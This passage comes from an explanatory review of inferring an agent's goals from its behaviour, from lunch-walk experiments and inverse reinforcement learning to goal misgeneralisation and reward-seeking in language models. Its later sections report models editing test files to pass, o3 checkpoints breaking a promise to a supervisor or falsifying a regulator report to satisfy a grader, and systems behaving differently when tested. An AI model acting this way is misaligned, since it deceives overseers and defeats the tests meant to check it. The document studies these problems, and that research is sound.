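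Suppose that k is 1 per step, lunch at the café is worth 19, and a donut is worth 10. The nearer donut store is five steps from the start, in another direction. The second store is six steps away and the café is eight. The routes to these two share their first five steps. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 19/9, or about 2.1, and the nearer donut 10/6, or about 1.7, so Alice heads for the café. Five steps later, the café is three steps away and has a value of 19/4, or 4.75. The second donut store is now one step away, which makes a donut there worth 10/2, or 5, so Alice goes there instead.

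Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a naive agent, because she plans as if her preferences will not change on the way. Beth has the same tastes but is a sophisticated agent, which means she foresees the change. She takes a ten-step route to the café that avoids the second store, because the café's discounted value by that route, 19/11, is still slightly more than the donut's, 10/6. Both explanations work only for a narrow range of tastes. Without random errors, the café must be worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much as a donut to explain Alice's walk, and between 1.83 and 2 times to explain Beth's.

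Alice may instead have turned off by mistake, or she may prefer the second store's donuts. Repeated lunches can rule out a mistake. If she makes this mistake 10% of the time, the probability of three such lunches in a row is one in a thousand, whereas temptation or taste would make them nearly certain. But more lunches can't distinguish temptation from taste, because both predict the same walk every day. To separate them, the observer could ask Alice to place a lunch order in the morning that she can't change later. If donuts tempt her only when they are close, she will order from the café.

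Evans and colleagues wrote a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together. They gave it three lunch trips by the same agent in different layouts. The agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once, taking a long way round as Beth did. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This figure rose when the researchers made very noisy behaviour less likely in the prior, so it partly reflects their assumptions. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts, and could explain the trip to the café only as an error.

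### What people make of the same walks

In Evans and colleagues' first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had seen two earlier lunches that suggested the agent preferred the café, and they knew the agent had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice yielded to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

Without this background, people mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. Some suggested that Alice did not know about the nearer store, or that Beth was heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The program also gave temptation less weight, because temptation explains the walks only for a narrow range of tastes.

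In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% inferred that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result does not show that most people would make this inference. But it suggests that people do more than count meals, since the agent had chosen donuts twice as often.

If an observer understands how an agent errs, a mistake can reveal the agent's goal. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people a maze in which a red gem lay behind two doors and each key worked only once. The agent opened the first door without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second. The 18 participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. A Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and favoured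 a yellow one, which the agent could still reach without a key. The Boltzmann model assumes the agent has worked out the consequences of every action, so it cannot easily explain why the agent would waste a key.

The researchers' model combines the limited planning assumed in SIPS with occasional slips. Its judgements correlated with human ones at 0.87 across 16 walks. But models with only random action errors did slightly better when the agent took a few false steps and then corrected itself. In a second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell "paer", and people inferred "pear" before the agent corrected the order.

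### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

These studies considered only a few kinds of error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer when the kinds of error are not restricted. They assume the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, so observing more trajectories would add nothing.

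Suppose a colleague at the drinks machine always takes tea, takes coffee if there is no tea, and takes water only if there is nothing else. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit this policy:

- A rational planner picks the best drink, and the colleague values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0.
- An anti-rational planner picks the worst drink, and the values are −2, −1 and 0.
- A planner that ignores the reward picks tea, then coffee, then water, and the colleague may value the drinks in any way at all.

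The third pair proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them, namely the one that returns this policy whatever the reward. The second pair follows from a definition. If p is a planner and R a reward, let the reversed planner −p do with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

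A second environment could separate the presence, arrival and exit rewards, but not a pair from its reverse. Minimizing the expected total of −R is the same task as maximizing the expected total of R in every building and with every discount factor, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. The planner that ignores the reward needs an instruction for each new environment, but the observer can always supply one that matches the agent's policy there.

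The choice between such pairs makes no difference to prediction. A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares them to two physical theories with identical predictions, either of which a physicist may use. But someone who wants to please the colleague has to choose, because the first pair implies bringing tea and the second implies bringing water. Every reward fits the colleague's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, the loss under some reward is at least half the greatest possible loss.

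### Does simplicity help?

An observer might reject the anti-rational colleague as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
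2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that always returns this policy together with a reward of zero.
3. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

In the second step, the program for the policy can run the true planner on the true reward and present the result as a fixed policy. It therefore doesn't need a list of actions for every situation, which would be much longer than a short reward function. The reward is still in the program, but it now counts as part of the planner.

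"Slightly longer" depends on the programming language. An artificial language could represent the true pair with the single symbol 0 and require a very long program for every other pair. The argument therefore applies only to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Even in those languages, a small difference in length may matter, since ten bits change the odds by a factor of about 1,000 if each extra bit halves the prior probability. However, we have no reason to expect this difference to favour the true pair over its reverse, since picking the largest number and picking the smallest take equally short programs.

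Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair would have to describe human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and can change when someone hears a new argument. These points make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it. Even if it is false, the reversed pair remains a problem, because the reverse of the simplest pair is about as simple.

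Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct. It would not exclude the reverse of a reasonable pair, because the reversed planner and reward are about as complex as the originals.

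### What could rule out the reversed reward?

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. One such assumption is that people usually choose what they think is better. Evans and colleagues built this into their program by making every candidate agent favour options with a higher value at the moment of choice. The program could therefore never infer that Alice hated both the café and the donuts and was bad at avoiding them.

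The observer could also learn the planner from tasks in which the reward is known. For example, if we assume the colleague wants money, we can attach a cash bonus to coffee. A rational colleague will then choose coffee more often, and an anti-rational one less often. This works only if the colleague does want the money and uses the same planner for drinks with and without a bonus. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward in two separate steps, and found serious practical difficulties.

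Evidence from inside the agent may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house, which loses only if the opponent holds the other two tens. The opponent has been betting confidently. The player calls, either because she wants to win and expects to, given her cards, or because she wants the opponent to win and expects him to, given his confidence. If the player were a computer program, we could read whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour, and whether it calls when its chances are good or when they are bad. But we would have to be sure that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that, and the corresponding parts of a human brain don't have labels.

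### How wrong can the agent model be?

No practical model of human choice is completely right. Skalse and Abate therefore derive exact conditions for how far an agent can depart from each standard model before the observer draws false conclusions about its reward. How far it can depart depends on what the observer wants to know.

Suppose an observer uses the Boltzmann formula and only needs the best policy for the same environment. The formula treats the most frequent action in a state as the best one, so the inferred reward gives the right policy exactly when the agent's most frequent action is the best one in every state. With two options, the agent can choose the worse one almost half the time and the inferred policy will still be right. An incorrect β doesn't change the policy either, because it only changes the scale of the rewards. But Alice's bias makes the wrong turn her most frequent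 choice at one place on her route, so the inferred policy is wrong there.

An observer who needs the size of the rewards has much less room for error, because inferred rewards depend on the logarithms of probabilities. For example, the exit reward makes the employee try the locked kitchen door 99.99% of the time. If the employee wasn't paying attention in 1% of all decisions, with the door open or locked, and chose at random in those cases, they would try the locked door 99.5% of the time. An observer who didn't allow for these lapses would estimate the value of being in the kitchen, compared with the office, at 7.8 instead of 12. With the presence reward, the same lapses would change the estimate only from 2 to 1.97. More recordings would make both estimates more precise but would not remove the error.

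An observer's errors about the agent's options can be worse. An observer who does not know the library is closed may take a trip to the canteen as evidence that the walker dislikes reading. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about the available choices were sometimes catastrophic. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

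### When the observer knows the bias

Even a correct model of a bias may not show what the agent would choose without it. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, the person can exercise and later enjoy the benefits, or go home without exercising. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, and going home is worth 0. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan has a value of

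−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising has a value of −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

Without random errors, a naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and does not buy it. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who keeps to the original plan and exercises.

Suppose the observer knows that the person is naive, knows k, and knows that the person makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1. The observer still cannot tell the reward above from a very different one:

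| | Wants to be fit | Likes buying memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Probability of buying | 73% | 73% |
| Probability of exercising once at the gym | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Both rewards predict the same choices on every visit, but only one implies that a friend should encourage this person to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment in which each episode must end within a fixed number of steps. For any reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only general exception is when both kinds of discounting reduce a reward equally for the first step of delay, which here would require γ =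 0.5.

A different choice can separate the two rewards in the table. Suppose the person must decide now whether to commit to a free session 30 steps from now, with the benefits arriving one step after the session. Someone who wants to be fit agrees 60% of the time, and someone who likes buying memberships agrees 49% of the time. Evans and colleagues also avoided some of this ambiguity by allowing only the restaurants to have value. Their program's hypotheses did not include Alice enjoying setting out for a café more than eating there.

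### Beliefs and preferences

A false belief can have the same effect on behaviour as a different preference. Suppose a walker chooses between a café worth 8 and a noodle shop at the same distance, and gets nothing if the noodle shop is closed. With β = 1, a walker who values noodles at 10 and is sure the shop is open goes there 88% of the time. So does a walker who values noodles at 20 but thinks the shop has only a 50% chance of being open. The value of noodles and the believed probability affect the choice only through their product, so observing more trips cannot distinguish the two walkers if their beliefs stay the same.

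Suppose both walkers now read on a reliable sign that the shop is open. The first still goes there 88% of the time, while the second nearly always goes. Experience can have a similar effect. If the shop is always closed, a walker who was sure it was open should stop going after a few wasted trips, whereas one who simply enjoys the route will keep going. More trajectories help in this case because the walker's beliefs change over time.

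Economists have to separate beliefs from preferences when they predict how people will respond to a new tax or price. Rawat and Rust's review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent by its discount factor, its reward function and its beliefs about where each action leads. By their count, an agent on a floor with 100 squares and five actions has 50,401 unknown numbers, 50,000 of which describe beliefs, and the agent's policy provides only 400 numbers from which to infer all of them.

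Economists usually make up the difference with assumptions:

- Under *rational expectations*, the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the economist can estimate from data.
- The economist knows the discount factor, or restricts the rewards in a way that reveals it.
- In every state, the economist knows the reward of one action, called an anchor. Alternatively, the whole reward function follows a formula with only a few unknown parameters.

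A model based on false assumptions can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly. Suppose the noodle shop is open half the time, but the walker who values noodles at 10 is sure it is always open. An economist who assumes rational expectations will infer a value of 20. That value reproduces the walker's past choices, but wrongly predicts that the walker will go to the shop nearly every time a sign says "open". A wrong anchor causes similar errors.

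Economists can also reason in the other direction and infer beliefs from a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players which assumed that servers want to win the game and that their beliefs have a restricted form. The researchers could then infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. Observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can also identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

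### Learning from people who all fall short

An observer may know roughly how well people perform without knowing what mistakes they make. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a declared limit for each demonstrator on how much reward that person loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

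Suppose two colleagues have the same tastes. One takes tea and loses at most 1 compared with the best drink, and the other takes coffee and loses at most 0.5. Coffee can then be worth at most 1 more than tea, and tea at most 0.5 more than coffee. Observing more cups from the same two people would not narrow this range. If a third colleague took water and lost at most 0.2, we would also learn that neither tea nor coffee is worth over 0.2 more than water.

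The declared limits are an assumption about the planner. If tea, coffee and water were worth −2, −1 and 0, the tea drinker would lose 2 compared with taking water, so the first limit excludes this reversed reward. The limits still allow a reward of zero for everything, because nobody would lose anything under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose whichever remaining reward most clearly ranks the demonstrators above a deliberately poor policy.

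Adding a demonstrator can never bring back an excluded reward. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are close to the right ones if some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal. They can also be close without any good demonstrator, provided that under every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's loss would exceed their limit. The demonstrators must then have varied strengths, and their limits must be close to their actual losses.

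The test used a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that moved the agent elsewhere. A demonstrator who did not know about a portal ignored it. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the learned reward, so 0 is best. The comparison method, based on maximum entropy, treats departures from the best policy as random.

| What each added demonstrator knew | Method | Loss, 1 demonstrator | Loss, 20 demonstrators |
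|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal than the previous one | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal than the previous one | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A single portal, different each time | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A single portal, different each time | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first two rows, the last demonstrator knew every portal and was therefore optimal. The other two rows are a better test because no demonstrator knew more than one portal. Adding demonstrators hardly helped the maximum-entropy method, which assigns high rewards to whatever demonstrators do most often, including the mistakes they share.

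A second test used a small language model trained on demonstrations from demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores preferred a perfect answer to a nearly perfect one in 64% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

In practice, the declared limits may be hard to choose. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, but they have no principled way to set the limits.

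### Repetition and variety

Whether more trajectories help depends on which explanations the observer is trying to separate:

| Competing explanations | More trajectories of the same kind | Trajectories in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip or stable preference | Help | Help |
| Temptation or taste | May not help | Help if the agent can commit in advance |
| False belief or taste | Help only if the agent's beliefs change | Help if the observer knows what the agent has learned |
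| Strong preference pursued carelessly or weak one pursued with care | Do not help | Help only if some reward has a known size |
| A reward or its negative, with the planner reversed | Do not help | Do not help without an assumption about what the agent wants |

New situations help an observer tell explanations apart only if the observer knows what stays the same across them. Alice's morning order is informative if her tastes are the same in the morning as at lunchtime and she is not ordering merely to impress the person asking. Some AI systems behave differently when they detect a test, which makes it harder to apply what an observer learns in one situation to another.

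## Can behaviour show what a trained AI system pursues?

The designers of an AI system usually know which reward they used in training, but they have to infer what the system learned to pursue, because several goals may have earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated this problem experimentally and compared it to the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning.

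### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the game, and nothing else gives a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent is a neural network that sees only the pixels on the screen. A program generates the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study with the same design, trained its agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

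In all those training levels, seeking the coin and running to the right end produced the same behaviour. The researchers then placed the coin at random in places the agent could reach, so that the two goals required different paths. The trained agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies competently. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

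An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often than an invisible one, so it may have had a weak interest in the coin. But *CoinRun* reports an excess of 3.63% for an agent trained in the ordinary way, and suggests that such an agent may simply be good at staying alive.

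Moving the coin away from the right end of the level still leaves more than one possible goal. The agent might have been heading for the wall, for example, although further tests supported "move right" over "move to the wall". In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way). The training data did not favour either colour or shape, so the choice depended on what this kind of network learns most easily.

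An agent that earns little reward in a new level may have the wrong goal, or it may have no goal that makes sense there. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities of its trajectory τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d).

The first sum runs over reward functions that an agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed policies d that do not pursue anything. The agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal if the first probability is higher on average and the agent earns little reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate reward function. This conclusion depends on the priors, because a policy that ignores the reward can always reproduce the behaviour.

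### How much variety is enough?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

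An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

The extra levels may not need rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent, ACE, that kept learning on levels with the coin in new places, without reward information for those levels, and reportedly went for the coin. Such levels can show that the coin and the right end are different goals, but not which one the designers meant.

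Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the unintended goal is also best for the intended one, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the unintended goal loses more than a set amount C of the intended reward.

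Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal can lose at most 0.01 on average in training. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can stop with this agent. But if every level the agent meets after training is distinguishing and C is 0.5, it will lose more than 0.5 on average. The theorem shows only that training may produce such an agent, and the 2% result in CoinRun shows that it may also produce a better one.

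Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible total reward in a level and what the agent gets. A second program searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program keeps producing such levels. An ideal agent that can see the whole level has zero regret in every level, so an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of this ideal loses at most 0.02 on average, whatever mixture of these levels it is later given.

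In the grid-world experiments, training on randomly chosen levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing methods that search for high-regret levels were more robust, and the more advanced ones were more robust still, but they sometimes failed too. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the worst levels, that the designers can generate levels where the goals diverge, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

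### When the other goal is a high score

Moving the coin reveals an agent whose unintended goal is to run to the right end, because the reward moves with the coin and the agent gets a lower score. But an agent whose unintended goal is to get a high score would follow the coin wherever the designers put it, so no variation of the levels would lower its reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies this possibility in language models. A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's answers, for example by running tests on its code. The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents the grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that tries to satisfy its grader acts like one that tries to satisfy its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers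 want. The two would act differently if they believed that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

Stating this belief in the prompt may not work, because a capable model may doubt the statement or take it for a test. When the researchers described such a conflict to GPT-5.5, it treated the description as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. They therefore used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and manuals that all describe a world where some claim is true. The documents, about 4,600 for each claim, described what people or graders prefer but never how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate what it read.

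Most of the claims were about harmless coding style choices, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The documents attributed these preferences to the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. The researchers invented the EU rules as a control, because such rules are unlikely to affect how a model writes code.

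### Why the beliefs must be opposed

Suppose the documents say only that the grader rewards comprehensions, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users must like comprehensions too and be trying to please the users. In practice, a model the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to comprehensions. In these early experiments, behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named.

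The solution was to train two copies of the model with opposite pairs of beliefs:

| What the model does | Copy 1: grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Copy 2: grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Copy 1 minus copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the grader | More comprehensions | Fewer comprehensions | Positive |
| Serves the users | Fewer comprehensions | More comprehensions | Negative |
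| Prefers comprehensions regardless | Many comprehensions | Many comprehensions | Zero |

The model can no longer infer the users' preference from the grader's, because the documents state both. The second copy is needed to rule out a general tendency to use comprehensions, which would affect both copies equally. Højmark and colleagues usually measure the difference in log odds to compare habits that start from different levels. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is smaller than a rise from 89% to 99%.

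With only one pair of authorities, a model that tried to annoy users would give the same result as one that tried to please the grader, much like the colleague with a reversed planner and reward. The researchers used six pairs, which helps because a model that wanted to annoy users should also side with EU law against them.

### Testing the method on known aims

The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They started with gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI makes available for download, and trained one version to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for that authority in tasks where the three disagreed. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained the new version on the results.

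On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the aims of all three models. For example, the model trained to please the grader wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when only the grader wanted them than when only users did. The method was also mostly right on three other sets of coding tasks, but on those the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader's preferences when the grader and users wanted different things.

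Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate checks showed that the training to please users had worked least well. The trained version did favour users more than the original did. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the result. The method therefore seems more reliable for showing how a model's loyalties change than for showing which authority it favours most.

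### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding habits and two directions of belief.

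The later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The balance between users, leadership and EU law changed little. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have changed that balance too, so it does not easily explain the shift towards the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but weaker and mixed on the other two.

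The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded completing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It then chose whether to keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

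| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke the promise. The difference was also small early in training and large later in a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

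The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to this 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded task completion therefore hardly changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise in most runs. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. Because of this shared effect, it is better to compare the two copies with each other than with the original model.

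### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming problems. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. If the method measures a general interest in the grader, these models should follow the grader's stated preferences more closely, even though the documents never mention editing tests.

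In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference for or against comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b picked up cheating faster and reasoned about rewards more openly, which is consistent with the difference. The documents were also about OpenAI, so they may have been less relevant to Kimi.

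Højmark and colleagues give several reasons for caution:

- The evidence that training increased reward-seeking comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks.
- The method compares only the listed authorities. Something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence behaviour more than any of them.
- If a new model shows no difference, it may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. Models sometimes recalled the claims when asked but did not use them in complex tasks.
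- Fine-tuning might change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks.
- A more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs, and hide how it would otherwise have behaved.

The method also does not show why a model wants to satisfy its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or want it to protect another aim, for example by avoiding further training. Both motives would lead to the same behaviour as long as a grader is present.

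### What finite tests cannot rule out

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a general argument that behavioural tests cannot single out a system's aims if the system can respond to being tested. The argument makes three assumptions:

1. Testers see the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The system may respond to signs that are correlated with testing, such as the style of the questions.
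3. There are two possible sets of aims that produce the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, the two sets of aims stay tied however often the testers repeat their tests.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption and the definition of a tie, because that assumption already states that the two sets of aims agree on everything tested. But the assumption is easy to satisfy if we place no limits on what the aims may be, since a finite set of tests always leaves some situations out. The second assumption explains why adding tests may not help much. If the new tests have the same recognisable signs as the old ones, a system that responds to those signs will behave the same way in both.

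This also suggests a remedy, which is to make tests harder to recognise. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in a test or in ordinary use, and let I be the amount of information its observations give about which it is, measured in natural units. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any response can then differ between testing and use by at most

√(2I).

If I is 0.005, the limit is 10 percentage points. If the observations give no information, the responses must be equally frequent in both settings. A 10-point limit would still allow a system to do something harmful in one conversation in a hundred in ordinary use and never in a test, so rare failures require a much stricter limit.

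Santos-Grueiro cautions that the argument does not imply that a system that passes its tests is deceptive, or that testing is useless. Tests can still find failures and measure performance in the situations they cover. The theorem also does not establish how likely the hidden alternative is, so an observer with good reason to think a certain kind of training rarely produces such systems can keep that view. The aims of a system too simple to respond to signs of testing might still be identifiable.

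Evidence from inside a system can distinguish between two sets of aims that fit its behaviour equally well, if the aims involve different internal computations. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that present methods can guarantee this, but those methods have produced some relevant evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation affected what the model did.

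### Inferring a reward from text

An observer can try to infer a whole reward function from the text a model writes, rather than comparing a few named aims. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method that tracks how uncertain the result is.

The researchers began with models ranging from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and used reinforcement learning to make them less toxic. The reward came from a separate program that rates the toxicity of a text. For each prompt, they collected one short continuation from the original model and one from the retrained model. The method uses only these pairs to estimate what the retraining rewarded. The researchers know the true reward, so they can check the estimate against it.

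The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, R(o) = θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text o. The method treats each pair as a choice in favour of the retrained model's text o⁺ over the original model's text o⁻, with probability

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))),

which is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with a fixed number α in the role of β. The method starts with a broad prior over the weights θ and uses an approximate form of Bayes' rule to find a posterior. It does this in five rounds, each with new pairs, and takes the posterior from one round as the prior for the next.

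Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by adding up the logarithms of the variances of all the weights. For Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters, this sum fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. The inferred reward ranked 76% of pairs correctly after one round and 75% after five, so the large reduction in ambiguity did not come with better predictions about pairs, though it did improve the detection of toxicity in single texts. The reduction is spread over many weights, so the change in each is more modest. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers this model uses to represent a text, the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29%.

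The comparison does not show that working in rounds reduces ambiguity. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, so the difference must come from additional data or from the approximation.

The measure of uncertainty, the variance of the inferred reward, was still useful for detecting texts into which the researchers had inserted irrelevant marker words. It scored 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the toxicity rating alone scored 0.55 to 0.58. An auditor could use the variance to find texts for which the inferred reward is unreliable.

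The researchers also retrained the original model on the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model wrote meaningless fragments that contained no toxic words. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward and left the text readable. Retraining is a demanding test of an inferred reward because it pushes the model towards texts unlike those in the original data, and candidate rewards that agreed on that data may differ on the new texts.

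### Learning from the difficult pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on the most informative pairs. They used 20,000 pairs for each of four models with 135 to 410 million parameters, again before and after training against toxicity. While learning the reward, their method looks for failures, which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. It then adds a correction to the reward and requires a clearer preference on those pairs.

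Some versions of the method also use toxicity labels to find failures, while others use only the pairs. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The distance measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one, ignoring differences in scale and zero point, so lower is better.

| Standard method it builds on | How it finds failures | F1 score | Distance from the true reward |
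|---|---|---|---|
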